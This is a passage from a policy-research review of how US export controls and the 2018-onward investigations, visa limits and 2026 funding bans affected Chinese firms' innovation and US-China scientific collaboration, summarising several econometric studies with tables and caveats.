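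The sample also contains few very large companies, if any. Before listing, the average company in it had about 640 employees and revenue of about 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million. Huawei's revenue in 2019 was more than a thousand times larger. The 58 per cent fall therefore applies to medium-sized businesses, which have less money and political support than the companies Washington worries about most.

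The losses seem to grow over time. After one year, revenue was down 35 per cent and employment 17 per cent. After five years, revenue was down 82 per cent and employment 64 per cent. But the five-year figures come only from companies that BIS had listed before 2020, so some of the difference may be due to which companies were listed early.

Hayakawa and Yang found much milder effects among companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. In the year BIS listed them, their total assets fell by about 6 per cent and their income did not change significantly. Government subsidies to them rose by about 23 per cent. The increase went mainly to companies whose licence applications BIS presumed it would deny, while those whose applications it judged case by case built up their inventories instead.

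Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the kind of company each examined. Firms on the stock exchange can raise money more easily, and the Chinese government may be keener to rescue them. Hayakawa and Yang also treated every exchange-traded company in a blacklisted group as blacklisted, even if BIS had not named it. Some of those firms could still buy American goods normally, which would make the average effect look smaller. The gap is very large, with a 35 per cent fall in revenue in one study and no clear change in the other, so these differences may not explain all of it.

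### Firms that lost an American input

The strongest evidence that controls spur innovation comes from an older BIS rule. A draft published in July 2006 would have required a licence to export certain goods to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. The draft covered 77 categories. After companies objected, BIS removed 18, and the final rule of June 2007 covered the other 59, including some electronics and industrial machinery.

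Liu and colleagues compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with a comparison group that had imported only goods in the 18 removed categories. Both groups had bought goods that American officials considered sensitive, so they are more alike than an importer of precision machinery and a clothing factory.

The rule cut the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group, partly because American exporters could not tell which customers had military ties and preferred to avoid the risk. The firms' imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss.

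The same firms then increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent relative to the comparison group. Applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 per cent and unrelated ones by 41.6 per cent, so the firms were doing more than copying the American products they could no longer buy. Some may have redesigned their own products to manage without them. The increase in patenting lasted at least six years, until the data end in 2013.

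Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods reacted even more strongly. Their related patent applications rose by 361 per cent, while their other applications did not change significantly. This fits the idea of a protected market, since the suppliers concentrated on the goods that Americans could no longer sell freely. The percentage is so large partly because the suppliers had filed very few related applications before. The estimates imply a rise from about one related application a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11.

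The supplier result may also overstate the rule's effect, because the tax invoices that show who sold to whom begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. Liu and his co-authors assumed that the suppliers of 2014 had been suppliers all along. Some of them may have won these customers after 2007 because they had innovated, while suppliers that failed to innovate may be missing from the records.

The result for importers is more reliable, but the comparison is still imperfect. BIS chose which goods to remove by considering their military value, how much American companies exported and whether other countries sold them, so the removed goods differ from those that stayed controlled. Electrical equipment was one of the two largest categories of controlled goods, while optical and surgical instruments were one of the two largest categories of removed goods. If Chinese electronics firms were about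 to patent more anyway, the main estimates would include some of that growth in the rule's effect. When Liu and his co-authors matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the increase in patenting remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not.

Although the firms had more patents, their sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, so they were no better off, at least by 2013.

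### Firms on the Entity List

Cao and colleagues studied Chinese firms that the US government had blacklisted. They found 182 of these firms in a worldwide patent database and based their main estimates on those listed between 2013 and 2019. They matched these firms with others in the same sector that had similar patent records. The number of patents the blacklisted firms applied for fell by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent when patents are weighted by how often later inventors cite them.

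The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Blacklisted companies without such partners filed more patents than expected, mainly because they patented in more years. After being blacklisted, companies worked less with American inventors and more with inventors in richer Asian economies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

This suggests that losing contact with people may have mattered as much as losing parts. It isn't conclusive, because a company with American research partners probably also bought more American equipment and sold more abroad. The quality figure is also uncertain, because a fall in citations can mean that inventions got worse or that foreigners stopped paying attention to them.

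Other studies of blacklisted companies reached different conclusions. Anwar and his co-authors found that these firms innovated more after listing, especially those that relied heavily on American imports. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that companies' research spending relative to their size rose by 16.58 per cent in the year after listing, but their innovation output hardly changed or fell.

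Hayakawa and Yang suggest that such increases can result from shrinking assets. A company with assets of 1,000 million yuan that spends 60 million on research has a ratio of research spending to assets of 6 per cent. If its assets shrink to 940 million and it spends the same amount on research, the ratio rises to about 6.4 per cent, which could be mistaken for greater investment in innovation. In their data, research spending did not change significantly.

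The fall in assets probably explains only part of the rise in the ratio. A 6 per cent fall in assets raises the ratio by about 6.4 per cent of its original value, but Hu and his co-authors found a rise of 16.58 per cent. In another estimate, they also found that the amount spent rose. Hayakawa and Yang object that this estimate does not correct for how the US government chose its targets, which tended to be productive firms that already received large subsidies. Such firms might have increased their research anyway.

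Subsidies also give companies a reason to report more research, whether or not they do more. Zhao Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that Chinese firms had relabelled other expenses as research to qualify for an earlier tax break. Hu and his co-authors report that research spending rose most in state-owned companies and in firms that government industrial policy supported. Relabelling could therefore explain part of this rise, and why it produced no more patents.

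### Firms in the same technology field

Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, counted a technology field as sanctioned if at least one organisation working mainly in it was on the Entity List, even though most firms in such a field were not listed. In a 2022 draft with data for 2007 to 2019, Han and colleagues estimated that Chinese firms in sanctioned fields filed 8.7 per cent fewer patents and became 1.8 per cent less productive.

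The effects then spread beyond the sanctioned field. Downstream firms, which build on the field's technology, did worse, while upstream firms, which supply the technology it builds on, became more productive and produced more high-quality inventions.

Slides by Han and colleagues show that they identified upstream and downstream fields through patent citations rather than sales. If chip patents often cite patents on new materials, materials count as upstream of chips even if no chipmaker buys anything from the materials firms. The result therefore concerns the flow of ideas between fields and does not directly show that blacklisted companies placed more orders with Chinese suppliers.

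Cao and his co-authors applied the same method to other patent data and also found that patenting rose upstream and fell downstream. Blacklisting one company can also affect others in its field. Firms in the sanctioned fields that BIS had not listed filed slightly fewer patents too, especially if they had worked with American inventors.

The table compares the main results on Chinese innovation.

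| Study | Period | Firms studied | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2000–2013 | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | Importers of goods that BIS dropped from the draft | Research spending +49.1%, patents +41.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2000–2013 | Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods | Chinese suppliers of the dropped goods | Related patents +361% |
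| Cao and colleagues | Firms listed 2013–2019 | Firms on the Entity List | Firms in the same sector with similar patent records | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Anwar and colleagues | 1997–2021 | Firms on the Entity List | Matched firms not on the list | More innovation |
| Hu and colleagues | 2013–2022 | Manufacturers on the Entity List | Other exchange-traded manufacturers | Research intensity +16.58%, output flat or lower |
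| Hayakawa and Yang | 2015–2022 | Exchange-traded firms in blacklisted groups | Matched exchange-traded firms | Research spending unchanged |
| Han and colleagues | 2007–2019 | All exchange-traded firms in sanctioned fields | Firms in other fields | Patents −8.7%, productivity −1.8% |

### Which conflicts disappear

The 41.3 per cent rise in patents and the 9.9 per cent fall are the sharpest contrast in the table, but they are compatible because the restrictions differed. The importers of 2007 lost access to particular goods. They could still buy other American products and work with American inventors, and no government had told others to avoid them. The Entity List restricts almost everything American, and a listed company's foreign partners may leave even if the law lets them stay. It is quite possible that losing one input makes a firm more inventive, while losing most foreign contacts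 makes it less so.

The evidence is most consistent for suppliers. Liu and his co-authors found more related patents among Chinese suppliers of controlled goods, and both patent-citation studies found more innovation upstream. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* also reports more innovation among the Chinese suppliers of blacklisted firms, led by state-owned companies. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Cao and his co-authors borrowed their method from Han, Jiang and Mei. But Crosignani and colleagues found in business records that blacklisted companies did turn to new Chinese suppliers, as one would expect if controls create a protected market.

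The apparent conflict between the results of Hu and his co-authors and those of Cao and his co-authors also disappears when research spending, patent numbers and patent quality are considered separately. A company can spend more on research and get less from it if its engineers have lost their best tools and colleagues.

Han, Jiang and Mei measured how far Chinese and American technology had separated in each field by how rarely the two countries' patents cited each other. Greater separation was followed by more Chinese patents but lower profits and productivity at Chinese firms. In a 2026 summary, Han and colleagues call this "reinventing the wheel". A Chinese engineer who finds a new way to make a component that Americans already sell may deserve a patent, but the factory may end up with a more expensive or worse component than before.

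Liu and his co-authors checked whether the extra patents were copies. Since 2008, Chinese law has required a patented invention to be new worldwide, and the number of patents that the authorities later granted also rose. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a new invention can still have little commercial value.

### Which conflicts remain

Studies of blacklisted firms have still reached opposite results. Anwar and his co-authors found more innovation and Cao and his co-authors found less, although both matched blacklisted firms with similar ones. The two studies cover different years, and the meaning of an Entity List entry changed over time. In 1997 Washington used the list mainly against weapons programmes, so an entry then meant something different from an entry for a phone or chip company in 2019. That may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has shown that it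 does.

The evidence is mixed on whether the harm to firms fades with time. In *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, Yu, Wang and Zhang studied publicly traded Chinese companies from 2010 to 2017. They found that controls reduced innovation in the short term but led companies to spend more on their own research in the long term. Albertson and his co-authors found that blacklisted firms' intangible assets began to recover after four or five years, and suspect that new patents were the reason. But Cao and his co-authors, who looked at a shorter period, found that the fall in high-tech patents grew larger two years after firms were blacklisted.

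The finding that research spending did not change is also less certain than it sounds. Hayakawa and Yang could follow companies for only one year after the year of listing, and their sample included few blacklisted firms. More seriously, they note that the trade war could have frightened all Chinese technology companies, blacklisted or not, into doing more research. A comparison between the two groups would then show no effect even though total research had risen.

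That problem affects every study in the table, because difference-in-differences leaves out anything that changed for both groups. The Chinese government's chip funds and tax breaks went to many companies not on the Entity List, and managers who had watched the ZTE ban had good reason to look for Chinese suppliers before their own companies faced restrictions. Nobody has combined the gains of suppliers, the losses of blacklisted firms and the reactions of everyone else to estimate the overall effect on Chinese technology.

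### Faster progress from a lower starting point

The target of export controls can do more research than before and still have worse technology than it would have had without them. People who argue about whether controls spur innovation often mean different things by success, with some looking at the amount of research and others at the effect on the technology.

Suppose a Chinese company's technology scores 100 on some scale and would improve by 10 points a year with foreign inputs. A control pushes it down to 80, because the company has to use poorer Chinese machines. The company and its suppliers then work harder and improve by 12 points a year. (These figures are invented.) After t years:

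without the control: 100 + 10t

with the control: 80 + 12t

The two are equal when 2t = 20, so the company needs ten years to get back to where it would have been. More generally:

years to catch up = initial loss ÷ extra progress per year

In this example, the control speeds up progress by 20 per cent, so a study of research output would correctly find that it spurred innovation. But for a decade the company has worse technology than it would have had without the control. If subsidies pay for the extra effort and run out after five years, progress slows to 10 points a year again and the company stays 10 points behind permanently. If the effort instead builds suppliers that keep improving faster than foreign ones, the control backfires, because the company eventually has better technology than it would have had otherwise.

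Supporters and critics of the controls can therefore agree that blacklisted firms shrank, accept most of the evidence on Chinese suppliers, and still disagree about whether the controls are worthwhile. Supporters may want a delay of several years, while critics may care about who leads in 20 years. The studies provide only part of the evidence needed to weigh these aims, because they do not measure how much worse a firm's machines became or how quickly they improved. Albertson and his co-authors measured sales, and Liu and his co-authors measured patents.

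Both numbers probably depend on how far behind the target was. A company close to the best foreign technology loses less when it has to use its own, and it has the engineers to close the remaining gap. Consistent with this, Cao and his co-authors found that listing reduced patenting less among firms in the top tenth of their industry by patent holdings, and in sectors where China was already close to the United States. Fujian Jinhua's experience suggests that a beginner may never close the gap.

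American officials are most likely to target the Chinese companies that compete most closely with American ones, but the Entity List seems to hurt those companies' research least. Patents don't measure all of the damage, however. Huawei, for example, went years without new versions of its best phone chips.

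## Investigations, visa limits and US-China science from 2018

Export controls had not restricted most university research, but in 2018 the American government began to discourage contact between American and Chinese scientists. It investigated scientists with ties to China, prosecuted some of them and shortened certain student visas.

### Theft and hidden funding

A foreign government may have reason to steal basic research even though anyone can read the published results, because laboratories also hold unpublished data, samples and methods that may be worth a patent. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who worked at a children's hospital in Ohio, took the hospital's techniques for isolating exosomes, particles that cells release and that can help doctors detect disease. They founded a company in China to sell the techniques. Both pleaded guilty in 2020 and went to prison.

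The most expensive thefts were from companies. In 2019 Hongjin Tan, a scientist at the oil company Phillips 66, admitted stealing research on a product that prosecutors valued at more than $1 billion. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, got 14 years in prison for stealing formulas for drink-can coatings. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, got 20 years for trying to obtain General Electric's aircraft engine technology. His case shows that the Chinese state was behind at least some of the thefts.

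Hidden funding was a more common problem at universities. China's Thousand Talents programme paid scientists abroad to work in China, full-time or part-time, and some recruits kept their American jobs. Holding a second job was not theft and was often legal, but American funding agencies require applicants to list their other posts and grants so that officials can check whether a scientist has time for the project and whether someone else is already paying for it. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that some Thousand Talents contracts gave Chinese institutions rights to the resulting inventions or told recruits to keep the terms secret.

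In December 2019 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, concluded that hidden commitments were a real problem but that it could not judge their scale from the available evidence. It recommended that universities treat them as a breach of research integrity and that basic research stay open.

### The NIH investigations

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of medical research. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities about undeclared foreign funding, the diversion of inventions abroad and reviewers who leaked confidential grant applications. NIH then asked universities about particular scientists, often after comparing their grant applications with the funders and employers named in their papers.

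By July 2021 NIH had investigated at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 per cent of the cases involved money or activities in China, according to *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022). Few of these scientists appeared in court. But NIH could suspend a scientist's grant, and a university that feared losing its other grants had a strong reason to dismiss the scientist. The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists investigated by then had lost their jobs.

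### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. One of its aims was to pursue "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers whom China had drawn into passing on technology. The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in December 2021. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Another 23 concerned research integrity, typically an allegation that a scientist had not disclosed a Chinese post or grant. About 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

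About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. That is a low share for federal prosecutors, partly because many defendants were in China and out of reach. The cases against academics are better evidence of the programme's weaknesses.

| Scientist | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lied about a contract with a university in Wuhan and hid income from it | Convicted in December 2021; two days in jail, already served, and six months of home confinement |
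| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State | Hid Chinese posts and funding while using NIH grants | Pleaded guilty; 37 months in prison |
| Anming Hu, Tennessee | Hid a Chinese post from NASA, the space agency | Mistrial, then acquitted in September 2021 |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Left Chinese ties out of a grant application | Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, Kansas | Hid a Chinese post from his university and funders | Jury convicted him on four counts; judges had overturned all four by July 2024 |

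None of these five was charged with stealing technology or passing secrets to China. Prosecutors had to prove that a scientist knowingly made a false statement and that it mattered to the agency's decision. That was difficult when disclosure forms were vague and agencies had previously paid little attention to them. Prosecutors dropped Chen's case after Energy Department officials told them that he had not been obliged to disclose the ties in question.

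The Justice Department ended the programme on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no sign of racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. He promised to keep prosecuting espionage and to handle most failures to disclose through civil or administrative penalties.

### Shorter visas and Proclamation 10043

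In June 2018 the State Department began limiting visas to one year, down from five, for some Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields such as robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing. Students could still finish a five-year doctorate, because an American visa governs entry, not how long a student may stay. But those who went home after the first year needed a new visa to return, and a slow security check could interrupt their degree.

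Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed on 29 May 2020, went much further. It barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to any organisation that supported China's policy of military-civil fusion. Undergraduates were exempt. The government did not publish the list of organisations, so applicants could not be sure whether their old university was on it. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, estimated that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, up to about a quarter of the Chinese students who would otherwise start American graduate programmes in science and engineering.

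Biden kept the proclamation in force. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students who had Communist Party connections or studied in critical fields. Within weeks Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them.

### The main comparisons

Several research teams have used difference-in-differences to measure what happened to students and scientists. Flynn and colleagues studied both groups. Jia and her co-authors studied life scientists, who get most of their funding from NIH. Li, Ma and colleagues studied grants across the sciences in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026).

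| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese students starting doctorates | Other students starting doctorates | 129,223 | 15% less likely to enrol in the US |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Matched researchers in the US | 273,316 | Output down 8–11% |
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with past co-authors in China | Those with past co-authors only in other foreign countries | 113,226 | Papers down 2.1%, citations down 10.1% |
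| Li and colleagues | US scientists with at least three past papers with Chinese co-authors | Matched scientists with co-authors only in other foreign countries | 20,611 | Federal funding down 17.5% |

Flynn and his co-authors sorted people by name, whether or not they had ties to China, while the other two teams sorted people of any ethnicity by past collaboration.

### Students went elsewhere

Ethnically Chinese students became 2.2 percentage points more likely to enrol in a doctoral programme in an English-speaking country other than the United States, and Flynn and his co-authors found no increase in enrolment in China. The chance of enrolling in the United States fell more for students from the top tenth of universities, by 5.7 points against 3.5 for all ethnically Chinese students.

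Flynn and his co-authors estimate that 5,760 Chinese students stayed away from American doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019. They started from the 34,510 enrolled in 2015 and assumed five equal year groups, or about 6,900 new students a year. Their estimate is about 1,440 students a year, or 21 per cent of each year group. The headline figure of 15 per cent would give a total of about 4,100. Both totals are shortfalls against what the comparison group predicts, and people on campus would hardly have noticed them at the time. The total number of Chinese students in the United States kept growing until 2019–20, when it reached about 373,000, and then fell to about 266,000 by 2024–25.

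Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job in the United States. This is a small change, since about 85 per cent of all graduates in the sample stayed.

### Papers, citations and grants

Life scientists with past partners in China published only slightly less after 2018, but citations to their work fell by a tenth. Jia and colleagues interpret this drop as a loss of influence. It may mean that the scientists' work got worse, or that Chinese scientists cited their old partners less. The second would still be a loss for science, because fewer people would be using American research that was as good as before.

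The decline was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and had more collaboration with China. Among scientists with Chinese partners, those of Asian descent lost more of their NIH-funded and Chinese-funded publications. The harder-hit fields grew more slowly in both the United States and China, relative to 48 other countries. This last result is only a correlation across fields, but it suggests that science suffered in both countries.

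Li and his co-authors followed the money. Their regression uses the logarithm of each scientist's annual federal funding and gives a coefficient of −0.193, which converts to a percentage as follows:

e^(−0.193) − 1 = −0.175, or −17.5%

Funding from all sources fell by less, 10.8 per cent, though that estimate is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Some scientists had probably replaced federal grants with money from elsewhere. The scientists with Chinese partners were also more likely to stop publishing. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of them were still active, compared with 95 per cent of the comparison group.

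Some tried to escape by changing topic. Gang Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. To measure such moves, Li and his co-authors compared the journals that a scientist cited in a new paper with the journals cited in earlier ones, using cosine similarity. Suppose a scientist's earlier papers drew eight references from electronics journals and two from physics journals, and a new paper draws two from electronics and eight from physics. (These figures are invented.)

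similarity = (8 × 2 + 2 × 8) ÷ (√(8² + 2²) × √(2² + 8²)) = 32 ÷ 68 = 0.47

A score of 1 would mean the same mix of journals, and lower scores mean a bigger change of topic.

Among scientists who changed topic, those with Chinese partners got about as much federal money as the comparison group. Scientists with Chinese partners who kept their old topics lost funding. Changing topic gave no significant protection to scientists of Asian descent, and in high-risk fields such as nanotechnology and electronics, scientists who changed topic lost even more. Senior scientists lost more money than junior ones at first, but only senior scientists could limit the loss by changing topic.

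These results don't prove that changing topic protects anyone. A scientist who can win grants in a new field may be unusually able or well connected, and might have done well in the old one too. Li and his co-authors also defined high-risk fields as those that more scientists had left, so they partly selected the fields where things had gone badly.

### The effect in China

American officials wanted to stop China from gaining an unfair advantage, so the effect on Chinese science matters as much as the effect on American science. Flynn and his co-authors compared about 6,000 scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research with a similar number who had relied on British research. By 2019 the two groups' output had not diverged significantly, even when the researchers gave more weight to papers in leading journals.

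Philippe Aghion and colleagues found more damage in a 2023 study of Chinese researchers who had worked with American co-authors before the China Initiative. The average quality of these researchers' papers and co-authors fell relative to that of other Chinese researchers. The declines were largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. The group as a whole also worked less with Americans and shifted towards more basic research.

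The two findings are compatible. A scientist in Shanghai who stops working with an American can still read American papers, and losing a collaborator probably does more harm than losing touch with foreign research. Aghion and his co-authors also had data from after 2019, when the pandemic closed China's borders and the investigations had more time to take effect.

Chinese scientists cited American research less after 2016. Flynn and his co-authors compared the shares of references in papers from China that went to American and British work. The American share fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British one, and by 3.2 points for the highest-impact recent work. American teams kept citing Chinese research as much as before.

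The British comparison is less reliable than it looks. Chinese papers gave about 21 per cent of their references to American work and about 4 per cent to British work. If Chinese scientists had simply begun citing more Chinese research, and this had cut both shares by 8 per cent, the American share would have fallen by 1.7 points and the British by 0.3. That would produce the same gap of 1.4 points without any political tension. The two shares moved in parallel before 2016, so this explanation works only if the shift towards Chinese research sped up that year. British scientists were also working more with China after the Brexit vote, which could have kept the British share up.

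### Fear or formal rules

Flynn and his co-authors argue that perceived hostility drove most of these changes and that formal rules had a smaller effect. This matters for policy because a government can repeal a visa limit quickly but can't so easily persuade people that they are welcome.

The application calendar supports them. Doctoral students who started in autumn 2018 had mostly accepted their places by April of that year, before the one-year visas in June, the NIH letters in August and the China Initiative in November. Yet by then ethnically Chinese students' chance of enrolling had fallen by five percentage points relative to 2015. Earlier research also found no rise in student visa refusals for Chinese applicants that could explain the decline.

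But the same timeline weakens the claim that the change began in 2016. Students who started that autumn had usually chosen a university by April, before Trump had secured the Republican nomination. Papers published in 2016 were often written in 2015. Campaign speeches might have put off a few applicants, but something else may have caused at least part of such an early change.

Better prospects in China could explain why some established researchers left. Chinese universities were improving quickly, the government paid well to bring scientists home, and the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning from the United States had been rising for years. But these prospects don't explain well why the students went to other English-speaking countries. They also can't easily explain why ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries were affected, or people with Chinese surnames and Western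 first names, who were probably Chinese Americans. Few people in either group would have been considering a career in China.

Differences between American states are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Chinese applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states, where applicants may have expected to be less welcome. But many of the most famous American universities are in Democratic-leaning states, and a student with improving options elsewhere would probably give up a place at a lesser-known university first.

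Jia and her co-authors found that output fell by 2.1 per cent among the 35,140 established scientists in their affected group. Even if all 214 scientists known to be under NIH investigation had belonged to this group and had stopped publishing completely, its output would have fallen by only about 0.6 per cent, assuming they were of average productivity. Most of the decline must therefore have come from people NIH had not investigated, unless the 214 were several times more productive than their peers.

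Interviews and a survey suggest why. Several of the 12 scientists Jia and her co-authors interviewed had become reluctant to start projects with partners in China, and some had changed their research as a result. Yu Xie and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,304 Chinese-American academics, carried out between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. That could account for much of the funding loss that Li and colleagues found, even if reviewers treated applications fairly.

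The survey was run by an advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum. Worried people were probably more likely to answer it, so the percentages may be too high for Chinese-American academics as a whole. The survey also took place while Chen's and Lieber's cases were in the news.

The student data end in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain those results, but China's long border closure could have distorted the later studies. Jia and her co-authors found a significant decline in 2019 alone, which suggests the pandemic was not the only cause. Yet life-science papers can take a year or more to complete and publish, so it is surprising to see an effect only months after the NIH letters. Some scientists may have begun to withdraw earlier, as relations worsened.

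Hostility therefore explains the early fall in doctoral students better than formal rules do. After 2018, the effects of the two are much harder to separate for scientists already in the United States. These scientists were afraid partly because they had seen colleagues lose jobs or face trial, so a small number of investigations could affect thousands of people who had broken no rule.

### From disclosure to bans

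For several years after the China Initiative closed, American policy relied mainly on disclosure. A 2022 law barred scientists with federal grants from foreign recruitment programmes that the government considered harmful, but left decisions about most other partnerships to universities and funding agencies. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years, but narrowed it to exclude critical and emerging technologies.

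The second Trump administration began to replace case-by-case judgement with bans. In April 2025 NIH closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in China and five other countries, according to *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), from the Chinese medical website DXY (丁香园). The Pentagon audited the universities it funds and in October 2026 announced the end of more than 80 collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, has led the campaign for such measures in Congress.

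The National Science Foundation (NSF) provides about a quarter of federal money for basic research at universities. In July 2026 it announced that it would stop funding any work with organisations on the government's restricted lists, including the Entity List, or with their employees. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* also bars lead scientists on a grant from holding a post at a listed organisation or taking research money from it. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that NSF had previously weighed such ties case by case. NSF now judges that no safeguard would reduce the risk enough.

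The lists cover hundreds of Chinese organisations, including Beihang University, Sichuan University and Sun Yat-sen University. DXY did not find Tsinghua, Peking or Fudan listed as whole universities. A commentary in China's official Science and Technology Daily, *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), objected that the US government had drawn up these lists for other purposes. The Entity List, for example, restricts exports, and export rules exempt published basic research. The objection is accurate, but a funding agency may still refuse to pay for legal work.

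The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a much broader rule on 29 May 2026, which would apply to grants from every federal agency. It would ban the use of federal funds for any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration" with a covered foreign country or organisation, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026). China is covered as a foreign adversary, so the ban would apply to Chinese universities even if they were not on any list.

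OMB compared its proposal to the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 law that stops NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China. But Zhang (2026) pointed out in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* that the new rule would also reach projects with many partners. An American physicist might have to leave a collaboration of a thousand people because a few of them work in China. Critics fear that the rule could cut off grants for American work at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Political appointees could grant exceptions, though one analysis of the Wolf Amendment found that the trouble of seeking approval discouraged NASA's leaders from proposing projects with China.

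Moolenaar wants Congress to write restrictions into law. In late 2025, negotiators dropped an earlier proposal of his from the annual defence bill after hundreds of academics protested. In May 2026, he introduced a bill that would bar scientists from working with any listed organisation while they hold a federal grant. The Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) defends such limits with evidence from its own investigations, federal enforcement cases and government inspectors.

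The three proposals would have quite different effects on, for example, an American chemist with an NSF grant who wants to work with a colleague in China.

| Partner and source of money | NSF ban | OMB rule | Moolenaar's bill of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan University (listed), on the NSF grant | Barred | Barred without an exception | Barred |
| Tsinghua University (not listed), on the NSF grant | Allowed | Barred without an exception | Allowed |
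| Sichuan University, on private American money | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

The last row matters because universities also have their own research funds. The law firm Schwabe confirms in *New grant regulations from OMB* that OMB's rule would still let scientists use non-federal money. Tsinghua recently hired Omar Yaghi, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at Berkeley. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) noted in *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026) that his former colleagues could keep working with him on NSF grants under NSF's ban but not under OMB's rule.

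One advantage of a ban based on published lists over the investigations of 2018 is that scientists can look up a partner in advance instead of guessing what an official will later find suspicious. The federation of American biology societies, FASEB (2026), had asked for defined limits and welcomed NSF's decision to name the lists. Published lists could reduce the chilling effect if they stay stable and the rules are clear. But in July scientists were still asking whether "collaboration" would include a conversation at a conference or a shared byline, and Denis Simon, a former head of Duke University's campus in China, predicted that Moolenaar would get more institutions added to the lists.

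The evidence from 2018 suggests that many scientists would also avoid partners the rules allow. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, expects universities to limit foreign ties in general and seek federal approval only when they must. The Science and Technology Daily commentary cites a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, which found that the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors had already fallen by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024.

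None of the three proposals was in force by late November 2026. NSF had planned to start its ban on 1 October, but received more than 3,000 comments on the guidance that contains it. It published a second draft on 28 October and took comments until 27 November. According to FASEB, this draft keeps the ban on listed organisations, protects attendance at open international conferences and removes the language based on OMB's proposal. Moolenaar's committee was still campaigning for legislation in October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence bill by then. The bill gave supporters of research limits another possible route.

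OMB's proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Many concerned other parts of the proposal, such as the power it would give political appointees over which research to fund. Congress then blocked the rule in a stopgap spending law, which passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The block expires on 11 December 2026, and unless Congress extends it, OMB can issue the final rule after that date. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the rule, warns in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that some agencies are already copying parts of it into their own policies.

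## AI researchers, AI papers and the flow of ideas

American AI research relied heavily on foreign scientists when the restrictions began. The best figures come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference whose reviewers accept roughly a fifth of the papers they receive. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute, took 675 authors of papers accepted in 2019 and looked up where each had earned a first degree and where each now worked. Of those in the United States, only 31 per cent had earned that degree there. Another 27 per cent had earned it in China and 11 per cent each in India and Europe, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

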